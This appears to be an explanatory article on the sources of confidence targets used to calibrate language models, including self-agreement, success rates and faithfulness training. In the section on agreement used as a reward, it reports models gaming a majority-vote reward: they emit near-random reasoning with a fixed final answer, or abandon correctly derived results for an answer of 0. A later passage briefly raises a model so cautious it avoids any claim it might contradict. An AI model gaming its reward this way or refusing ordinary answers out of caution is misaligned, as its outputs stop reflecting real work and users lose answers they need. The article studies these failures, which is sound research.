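# Where the target confidences used to train AI models come from, and what each source assumes

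## What a confidence target is and how a model learns from it

A confidence target is the number that a training procedure treats as the confidence a language model should have stated. Most language models will state a probability for an answer if asked ("Confidence: 80%"). This stated confidence is useful if it shows a reader which answers to check or lets software pass doubtful questions to a stronger model, but without special training it is rarely good enough for either. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per question from three open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at high confidence, as the right ones did.

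Training can change this, but someone must first decide what confidence the model should have stated. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and the model answers "1869". The target could be 100%, because the answer is correct. If the same model gives 1869 in only six out of ten attempts, 60% seems fairer. A stronger model with an encyclopedia article in its input might assign the answer 99%. Each number is a defensible estimate of a different probability, and the choice of number affects how the trained model behaves.

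### Scoring stated confidence

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Formally, Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C, where C is the stated confidence and Z is the outcome label, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Naeini and colleagues introduced in 2015 and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) adopted as its main measure. With answers sorted into bins by confidence, ECE is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size.

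Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome label, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and discrimination.

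Take ten answers, six of them right. The model gave 90% to five answers, of which four were right, and 30% to the other five, of which two were right. Confidence is off by ten points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.10. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, ties in 10 and has the lower confidence in 2, which makes the AUROC 17/24, or 0.71. The squared errors add up to 2.10 over ten answers, a Brier score of 0.21. Here are those figures beside two other ways of labeling the same answers:

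| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, 30% on five | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 80% on the first five, 40% on the others | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Wang and colleagues point out that a model gets a perfect ECE if it always states its average accuracy. Its confidence is then useless for deciding which answers to trust. By contrast, the changes in the last row, from 90% to 80% and from 30% to 40%, remove the calibration error but keep the ranking, so the AUROC doesn't change. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that training worked.

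The Brier score has one more property that matters for training. It is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other statement does as well. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states c. The expected squared error is

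p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

and the right-hand side is smallest at c = p and nowhere else. Not every sensible-looking formula behaves this way. If the penalty were the plain distance between c and the outcome, the expected cost would be p + c(1 − 2p), which keeps falling as c rises whenever p is above one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best by claiming certainty.

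### What squared error teaches

Training rarely has access to p. It has a target T, which may be an outcome label, a vote, a price or another model's estimate, and T may differ between two cases that look identical to the model. Call whatever the model can see x. For any statement c,

E[(c − T)² | x] = Var(T | x) + (c − E[T | x])²

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right does not depend on c, so the model does best by stating the average of T given x, which makes the second term zero. Most of the differences between sources of targets follow from this result.

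Image processing offers an unusually clear demonstration of this old statistical result. In *Noise2Noise*, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues (2018) trained networks to clean up grainy photographs using only grainy targets, whose random noise averaged to zero. The networks learned the average target for each input, which is the clean picture. They scored 31.61 decibels on standard test images, against 31.63 for networks trained on clean targets (higher is better). Squared error failed when the corruption was stray text printed over the pictures, because the text was medium gray on average and the outputs drifted toward gray.

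The same is true of confidence targets. Suppose a certain kind of answer is right 70% of the time. An outcome label for such an answer is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The success rate, meaning the share of a model's repeated answers that match the known correct answer, has a standard deviation of 0.065 if it comes from 50 attempts. Both average 0.7, so a model can learn 0.7 from either with enough training data, though it needs more data if it learns from outcome labels. But if a source assigns 0.9 on average to answers of this kind, the model learns 0.9, and more targets from that source only make it learn 0.9 more precisely.

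The condition "given x" matters here. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, but one attempt contains a clean derivation and has a 90% chance of being right. The success rate is about 0.6 for every attempt at that problem, good or bad, so it is an unbiased target for the question but a biased one for this answer. Wang and colleagues work out the bias for a compromise target that gives equal weight to the success rate over 50 attempts and the outcome label. In the example, this target averages about 0.75, which is closer to 0.9 but still too low. In exchange for that bias, its variance is roughly a quarter of the variance of the label alone.

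By the earlier formula, a model that states t when the true probability is p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (t − p)². The first term remains even if the model states the true probability, and the second is the excess due to bias. An error of five percentage points adds 0.0025, and an error of thirty adds 0.09. Because the excess is never negative, overconfidence on one question cannot offset underconfidence on another, as it can in the ECE when both fall in the same bin.

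### Why written confidences are different

All of this assumes that training minimizes squared error, but often it does not. The simplest way to teach stated confidence is to write the target after the answer in example text ("Confidence: 95%") and train the model to predict that text. The standard loss for predicting text, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (the word or piece of a word) that came next. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) notes that this loss treats all wrong numbers alike. If the target is 95, putting probability on 94 is penalized as much as putting it on 5.

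Cross-entropy is also a strictly proper scoring rule, but it scores the prediction of which number appears in the text. Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that a model trained this way learns the whole distribution of targets for an input. The usual decoding method, which picks the most likely token at each step, approximates the most common target. That is the best output if only an exact match counts, but the best output for squared error is the mean.

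The gap between the most common target and the mean is large when the targets have two peaks. Suppose that for some kind of input, 60% of the targets are 0.95 and 40% are 0.05. The mean is 0.59, but the model outputs 0.95 because it is the most common target. If 0.59 is also the true probability, the excess Brier score is 0.36², or about 0.13. Sampling from the learned distribution instead of taking its peak raises the excess to 0.19, because although the outputs then average 0.59, each one is far from it.

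Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 trivia questions. The targets ran from 5% for a question the model got wrong in all ten attempts to 95% for one it got right in all ten, and 84.6% of the questions had one of those two targets. Despite the title, these targets are success rates, because they count correct attempts. On 1,000 new questions, the trained model gave 5% to 494 answers and 95% to 498. It was right on 22.3% of the first group and 77.1% of the second. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77, so the model got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but relabeling the two groups 22% and 77% would cut the Brier score by a further 0.03 without changing the ranking. One would expect this collapse to two values from a model that outputs its most common target. But Cacioli did not train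 a squared-error version for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse is due to the loss and how much to the mostly extreme targets.

One way around the problem is to leave training unchanged and average over the model's possible answers, either by drawing several numbers from it or by looking up the probability of each possible number. On a task of rating sentence similarity from 0 to 5, Lukasik and colleagues found that averaging 16 samples cut the typical error of their smallest model from 1.08 to 1.03, and that of their largest from 0.63 to 0.61. These gains are modest and depend on the model having learned a good distribution. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on training models to grade text, cautions that a model fine-tuned with cross-entropy can still have high error after averaging, and describes a method that includes the squared error of the averaged number in training.

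*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss in another way. The model assigns a probability qᵢ to each permitted confidence i/N, for instance each whole percentage, and the loss is the squared error averaged over those probabilities, Σ qᵢ(y − i/N)², where y is the outcome label. The expected loss is a weighted average of the expected squared errors of the individual confidences, so it is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the confidence with the smallest expected error, which is the one nearest to p. A model that minimizes this loss therefore outputs that confidence under ordinary decoding. Reinforcement learning with a Brier-score reward has the same optimum.

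### Missing knowledge and chance

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more knowledge would remove. Someone who is 60% sure of the year the Suez Canal opened can look it up and move to nearly 0 or 100%. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance in the world, as in the next toss of a fair coin, and looking things up doesn't reduce it.

A simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows how much of a forecaster's uncertainty comes from ignorance and how much from chance. Each day the state of the atmosphere is a random draw with variance 1, and the weather is a second draw, also with variance 1, centered on that state. An expert who observes the state issues a forecast with variance 1. A "climatological" forecaster, who ignores the state and always issues the long-run distribution,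 issues a forecast with variance 2. Both pass the standard check of calibration. Half of the climatological forecaster's variance comes from not knowing the state, and the other half comes from chance, which the expert also faces. A model that always states its average accuracy is like the climatological forecaster.

Both kinds of uncertainty contribute to the same term in the Brier score, p(1 − p). For a factual question, that term can shrink toward zero as the model gets better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but for a forecast it has a minimum above zero. The sources of targets differ in which kind of uncertainty they capture. Some also add randomness that comes from neither the fact nor the evidence about it, such as the variation between sampled answers.

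### Five sources

Training experiments have taken confidence targets from five places, and each gives the probability of a different event:

- Agreement among a model's own samples gives the probability that another answer from the same model would match this one.
- Questions with known answers give the probability that the model's answer matches the key, either as a success rate over many attempts or through the outcome labels of single ones.
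- Human annotators give the probability that another person from the same pool would choose the same label.
- A teacher model gives its own estimate of the probability that the answer is right, based on information that the student, the model in training, may never see.
- Market prices and crowd forecasts give the probability that an event will happen, in the collective judgment of people who bet on it or predict it.

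Only the second is directly about whether the answer is right, and even it relies on an answer key or a grading program as a substitute for the truth. Li and colleagues object to several of the targets in earlier work. Using a model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions assumes that the questions are equally hard, repeated sampling adds computation and random noise, and using a model's judgment introduces that model's bias. The conditional-mean result implies that sampling noise is less serious than bias, because noise averages out with enough data. The error remains if a judge overrates a certain kind of answer, or if a group average is used when the model could have told the easy questions from the hard ones. Even a perfectly measured target can cause a large error. If a model gives 1859 for the Suez Canal in nine attempts out of ten, the agreement target for that answer is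 0.9, the chance that it is right is zero, and the excess Brier loss is 0.81.

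## Agreement among a model's own samples

Sample agreement is the easiest source of confidence targets to collect. Researchers can ask a model the same question twenty times and use the share of matching answers as the target. Because this doesn't require knowing the right answer, they can collect targets for hundreds of thousands of questions, including ones with no answer key. The drawback is that samples can agree on a wrong answer, as in the Suez Canal example, where nine out of ten gave the same wrong year. The harm depends on how often models repeat their mistakes and on whether a few correctness labels can correct for them.

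### Training on agreement, then on correctness

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, argue that correctness labels are normally used both to train a model to output a confidence and to tie that confidence to accuracy. Agreement could replace the labels for the first purpose. Their method, EliCal ("Elicitation-Then-Calibration"), has a separate stage for each purpose.

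In EliCal's first stage, the model gives each question a greedy answer, always taking the most likely next token, and then 20 more answers at temperature 1 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judges whether each of the 20 means the same as the greedy answer, and the share that do becomes the target confidence. If 14 of the 20 match, the target is 0.7. *SaySelf* (Xu et al., 2024) used an earlier version of this idea. It clustered sampled answers by meaning and set the target confidence by the size of the cluster. EliCal needs no clustering because it compares every sample with the greedy answer.

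The model then learns to predict the target from the question alone. Ni and colleagues freeze its original parameters, add small trainable matrices to its linear layers (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), and attach a "head", a linear function that turns the internal state at the last token of the question into a single number. The model therefore produces its confidence before the answer and never writes it as text. Training minimizes squared error, so the head learns the average agreement for questions with similar internal states and avoids the problems with written numbers.

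The second stage continues training the same matrices and head, with the same loss, on a small set of questions with known answers. The target is now the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct.

To test this at scale, Ni and colleagues built HonestyBench from ten public sets of factual questions with free-form answers. It has 567,647 training questions from five of the sets, about 38,000 test questions from the same five, and about 33,000 test questions from the other five. Here are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on four of the familiar sets and on all five together:

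| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultihopQA | ParaRel | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement measured directly from 20 samples | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Stage one only | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 labels without stage one | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Both stages, 1,000 labels | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All 567,647 labels without stage one | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

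With 1,000 labels, or 0.18% of the total, EliCal reaches 98% of the AUROC that the full set of labels gives. This slightly overstates the result, because random guessing already scores 0.5. EliCal gets 95% of the full set's improvement over random guessing, while 1,000 labels without stage one get 65%. The benefit was smaller on Llama3-8B-Instruct, where EliCal scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for directly measured agreement and 0.83 for the full set of labels. EliCal also used more than 1,000 labels in practice, because Ni and colleagues chose which version of each method's trained model to keep by its results on the in-domain test questions, which are all labeled.

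Noisy targets did little harm to stage one. With two samples per question, the target can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and these targets scored 0.68 when used directly as a measure of confidence. A model trained on them scored 0.71, the same as one trained on 20 samples per question. The conditional-mean result predicts this, because training with squared error averages out the sampling noise across similar questions, so the trained model can be better than its targets.

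Ni and colleagues also tested transfer to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, in a format absent from the training data. Models trained only on correctness labels did worse there than EliCal, even with all 567,647 labels. This is probably because training on labels from five datasets partly teaches a model which kinds of question in those datasets are hard, which helps little elsewhere. Agreement reflects how stable the model's own answer is, and the head can apparently still estimate this when the format changes.

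### What the labels repair

Stage two partly corrects the scale of the model's confidences. If a model agrees with itself too much, its confidences are all too high, and a few labels should be enough to lower them. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts, the ECE falls from 0.24 after stage one to 0.05 after stage two. On ParaRel, a set of questions generated from templates, it falls from 0.21 to 0.08.

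But rescaling the confidences preserves their ranking, so it can't explain why the AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 0.54 to 0.82. After stage one, the model's confidence on these questions separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The labels must have taught the model to recognize questions on which its samples tend to agree on a wrong answer.

The two stages help on different data. On TriviaQA, agreement is an excellent signal, and 1,000 labels alone give a much worse one. On 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, agreement is nearly useless, and the labels alone give most of the benefit. Ni and colleagues do not say why the datasets differ so much. Part of the reason may be that many questions in 2WikiMultihopQA have only two plausible answers, such as which of two films came out first, so wrong answers can't differ much from each other.

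### When wrong answers agree

Agreement can estimate the chance that an answer is right only if a model's correct answers coincide and its wrong answers scatter. More exactly, a share s of the answers with agreement s must be right. The target is then too low by 1 − s for the right answers and too high by s for the wrong ones, and these differences cancel on average. They cannot cancel at full agreement, because a target of 1 is exact for a right answer and too high by 1 for a wrong one, so any unanimous wrong answer makes the average target too high.

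Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, several times each. It has learned the right answer to 50 and a wrong answer to 15, and it guesses on the other 35, giving a different wrong answer each time. Agreement distinguishes the guesses from the learned answers. But only 50 of the 65 unanimous answers are right, so their target confidence is 100% when it should be 77%. Now suppose a larger model learns the right answers to 25 of the questions the smaller one guessed on, but keeps the same 15 wrong answers. It makes half as many errors, 25 instead of 50, but the share of its errors that are unanimous is 60% instead of 30%.

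Real models seem to follow this pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 for each question a model had answered wrongly, and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

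Tan and colleagues then measured how well existing methods find these errors. For each of four models they built one test set in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and another in which none was. These are the lowest and highest AUROC scores across the four models and two datasets:

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples (semantic entropy) | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
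| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The first method's failure is unsurprising, and scores fall below 0.5 because Tan and colleagues selected only the wrong answers for being unanimous, which makes them look more certain than the right ones. The last row shows that a classifier trained on correctness labels can find many unanimous errors from the internal states of the model that made them. The model therefore contains some evidence of the mistake that never appears in its samples. This fits EliCal's second stage, which also trains on internal states with correctness labels. The classifier's scores dropped to 0.69–0.79 when Tan and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, so what it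 learns about these errors depends partly on the subject.

A July 2026 audit shows more clearly how large the problem is on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people in a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions used in half of the experiment, the largest model, gpt-4.1, gave its most common answer in 89% of samples on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, agreement was lower, at 82%, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 52%.

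For gpt-4.1, agreement reached 80% or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. A model trained on these targets would state a confidence of at least 0.8 in answers that were right 52% of the time. Its excess Brier score on those answers would be at least 0.28², or about 0.08. Drawing more samples would not help, since 50 per question is already plenty. On more than a quarter of the questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though participants wrote their own prompts.

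Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the subject matter. Ding shuffled the answer options for 48 of the questions. Across three orderings, gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer kept the same content on only 35% of questions, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. When every sample uses the same order, a preference for a certain position can't be distinguished from certainty about the answer.

The other half of the audit used problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement predicted correctness better there, with rank correlations from 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Wrong answers can scatter much more widely among a thousand possible answers than among four. But gpt-4.1's agreement on AIME averaged 46% and its accuracy was 17%, so confidence targets based on agreement would still have been much too high.

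### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model could expose unanimous errors if they were peculiar to each model. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Combining their classifier with one trained on a second model's internal states raised the score on unanimous errors in an unfamiliar dataset from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88.

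Ding found less encouraging results when he compared gpt-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When gpt-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 15 (67%), while a baseline that accounted for the options each model tends to choose predicted 31%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 10 out of 14 (71%), against a predicted 38%. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 out of 12 (50%), against a predicted 27%, a difference that could be chance. All four models got the same six questions wrong. The samples are small, and Ding suspects that a few questions have faulty answer keys, which would make capable models appear to share an error.

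Tan and colleagues measured how often a second model repeated the first model's unanimous errors, while Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. If gpt-4.1 was wrong on about half of the 46 questions, as it was on GPQA overall, then the smaller Claude models repeated its error on roughly 40% of them, which is still far above 9.6%. The rest of the gap is probably because Ding's questions were harder and offered only three wrong answers. Agreement between different companies' models is thus better evidence for an open-ended answer than for a multiple-choice one, but it isn't independent confirmation of either.

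### What happens when agreement earns a reward

EliCal keeps the model's original parameters frozen, so training changes neither the model's answers nor the agreement it learns to predict. Other researchers have used agreement as a reward for the answers themselves, which lets the model raise its score without becoming more accurate.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, write 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer among the 32, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the rewarded solutions more likely. At first, accuracy on competition problems outside the training data roughly doubled, and on two of three training sets accuracy matched the best result from rewarding correct answers.

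On the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, then collapsed as the reward shot up. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This maximizes the reward, because samples that all give the same answer always agree. The same thing happened on an easier set with longer training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on science questions with this kind of reward, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel after deriving the correct formula. Both answers earned the full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of the majority answer fell sharply when the same model and two newer Qwen models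 were trained on mathematics.

The reward distorts confidence well before the extreme case, in which the model gives every question the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given question, this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Once this has happened for every question, the agreement target is always 1, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its ECE equals the model's error rate.

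Several methods can delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with correctness labels for 1% of the data. They also delayed the collapse by using majority answers collected once from the original model, and by training only on the third of the problems with the largest majorities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that is triggered when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey notes that the reward in such methods still comes from the model's own answers.

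*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why the early gains are real by comparing how majority-vote rewards and correct-answer rewards change a model's parameters. After correction for sampling noise, the two changes pointed in the same direction, within measurement error, in each of five models. Wrong majorities did little harm because they changed the parameters in different directions, and these changes canceled out over a large batch of problems.

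The effect of label errors depended on whether the errors had something in common. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct-answer labels at random, the direction of the change stayed the same. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on solution length, the cosine between the two directions fell from 1 to 0.29. They expect majority rewards to fail on widespread misconceptions for the same reason. Their training runs were short, and correct-answer rewards still worked better. After 20 steps on a standard set of mathematics problems, majority rewards had raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while correct-answer rewards had raised it to 84.5%.

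This defense of agreement as a reward does not apply to agreement as a confidence target. The errors of wrong majorities can cancel when they push a model's reasoning in unrelated directions, but the confidence target for a wrong answer is always too high. Wilson and colleagues' own runs show the effect. The average majority reward equals the average agreement, so the amount by which it exceeds accuracy measures how overconfident agreement is. With majority rewards, this gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during training, even as the model got better at mathematics. With correct-answer rewards, it stayed between 0.09 and 0.10.

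### Confidence as a report of the model's own state

Some researchers would say that accuracy is the wrong standard for judging agreement. On their view, stated confidence should report how uncertain the model is, whether or not that uncertainty matches its accuracy. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the most developed case for this aim, which it calls faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" in a model's output should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

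Their argument is partly about feasibility, since determining whether an answer is true takes information about the world that the model may not have, while determining whether its answer is settled takes only information about the model itself. Yona and colleagues add that good calibration is not enough to separate correct answers from wrong ones. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. It would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce the error rate to 5% by declining to answer. They would prefer that the model give the doubtful answers and mark them as doubtful.

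Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models for this purpose with a method called RLMF. The model writes a confidence after each sentence, and a reward compares it with the agreement between that sentence and other samples. The model must also predict how faithful its confidences are overall. If F is the share of sentences whose confidence is close enough to the agreement, and F′ is the model's prediction of that share, its self-assessment scores

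Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

Training multiplies the faithfulness part of the signal by 1 + Z for responses that are more faithful than average, so faithful responses with accurate self-assessments gain the most. Additional rewards for correct answers and ordinary calibration keep the model from getting worse at either.

After training on 2,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness score over ten datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. After reinforcement learning without the self-assessment, its score was 0.51. Llama3.1-8B's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 without the self-assessment. Both models finished above Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger Google model, which scored 0.70.

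Faithful confidence is useful to someone who can act on the model's indecision. It separates guesses from settled answers, which is impossible if the model says "90%" about everything. A program can use it to identify when another sample or a web search might change the result, and a user can use it to see when rephrasing the question may produce a different answer.

Agreement among a model's samples measures its consistency, not the chance that its answer is right. A model that says the Suez Canal opened in 1859 in nine samples out of ten and states 90% confidence is perfectly faithful, although the canal opened in 1869. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less faithful than the trained Qwen3-8B but answered 78% of the questions correctly, against 57%. Llama3.1-8B reported its agreement more faithfully after RLMF than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but that agreement was a poorer guide to accuracy.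 Liu and colleagues report a Brier score comparing agreement with accuracy, where lower is better, of 0.26 after RLMF and 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Yona and colleagues accept this limit. They call the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only better knowledge can remove them.

It is also somewhat unclear which confidence a faithful report should match, because agreement depends on the sampling temperature. If a model gives one single-token answer with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4 at temperature 1, the split at temperature 0.5 is 0.69 to 0.31, and at temperature 0 the model always gives the first answer. Each setting produces a different "internal" confidence for the same model and question. The targets can also go out of date. Yona and colleagues note that a fixed training set reflects what the model was unsure of when the examples were collected,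 and later training may change that. EliCal avoids this problem only because it freezes the model.

Not all supporters of consistency think it can replace correctness labels. In *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose training models so that their answers to related questions fit together and their descriptions of themselves match their behavior. They treat calibration as one such self-description. But their formula requires the stated confidence to match the share of the model's samples that are correct, and they note that the model can't compute this without an outside source of truth. They also warn that a consistency objective on its own may have degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict.

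Settling for faithful reports makes the most sense if models contain no usable information about their accuracy beyond the agreement among their samples. The experiments with labels suggest that they do contain some. EliCal's thousand labels raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.84 without changing any answers, and Tan and colleagues' classifiers detected many errors that every sample repeated. Yona and colleagues are still right that this falls well short of cleanly separating correct answers from wrong ones. They estimate that even a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

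## Success rates on questions with known answers

Checking a model's answers against an answer key can catch mistakes that the model makes consistently, which measuring agreement among its answers would miss. If a model is asked ten times when the Suez Canal opened, and it answers 1859 nine times and 1869 (the correct year) once, its success rate is 10%, even though nine of its answers agree. Training on success rates can therefore teach a model to have low confidence on questions it consistently gets wrong. The drawback is that this method works only for questions whose answers are already known.

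### Accuracy on a type of question

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write a confidence after each answer to an arithmetic question. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, such as addition, rounding and finding remainders, divided into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. The target confidence for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. If GPT-3 got 44% of a sub-task right, every answer in it, right or wrong, had the target "44%".

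The training questions involved only addition and subtraction, and two test sets measured whether the confidences stayed calibrated on other kinds of questions. One used multiplication and division, which were somewhat harder for GPT-3. The other had questions with many right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these and 21% on the training questions, so good calibration required higher confidences than most of the training targets.

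On the questions with many answers, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.22. The best constant confidence from the training set scored 0.34. The model had adjusted in the right direction but was still underconfident. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant's 0.153.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their targets might assign a low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. A group target suits every question in the group only if the questions are all equally hard for the model. If they aren't, a model that learns the target has an excess Brier score equal to the variance of the true probabilities within the group. Suppose the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 5% chance on the others. If it states 50% for all of them, its ECE is zero, but its excess Brier score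 is 0.45², or about 0.20.

A model can also learn little more than the average success rate when every case has its own target. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict its success in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. In the early steps of a task, where the success rate was 20.1%, training cut the Brier score from 0.229 to between 0.137 and 0.157, depending on the method. Stating 20.1% every time would have scored 0.161, so about three-quarters or more of the improvement could have come from learning the average. The rest came from better separating likely successes from likely failures. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

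### Accuracy on each question

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave each question its own target. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, from models with up to 52 billion parameters. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Cross-entropy on these labels is lowest when the predicted probability of "I know" is two-thirds, so the copies together act as a target of 0.67. A head attached to the model learned to predict this probability from the question alone. The largest model's head had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and was well calibrated.

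A success rate is only the chance of a right answer, though the labels suggest that the head measures knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a counterexample, in which a model responds to "Name a composite integer between 1 and 100" by picking numbers at random and is right about 75% of the time.

It is also unclear how much such a head learns about its own model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different training data. The first model's confidence averaged 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other model got right. For the second model, these averages were 48% and 41%. These small gaps suggest that the heads mostly learned which questions are hard for models in general.

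A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the success rates of Kimi K2.6, a model from another family. By Brier score, its predictions were at least as accurate as those of a version of Kimi trained on the same targets. Although a success rate is specific to one model, another model can learn to predict it without access to the first model's internal state.

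Cacioli's experiment on Gemma 3 4B shows how much the choice of training questions matters. Its "self-consistency" targets are success rates, so they need an answer key. The targets that Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe with the same term in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* also need one.

Cacioli preregistered a plan to train only on questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn from wrong answers. This filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, and 963 of the remaining 1,107 had the highest target, 95%. The trained model gave nearly every answer high confidence, and its AUROC on new questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. The plan's decision rule required stopping after this result. The targets no longer matched success rates because, among questions that look alike to the model, the filter kept those the model usually got right. Their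 average target was therefore far above the model's real success rate on such questions.

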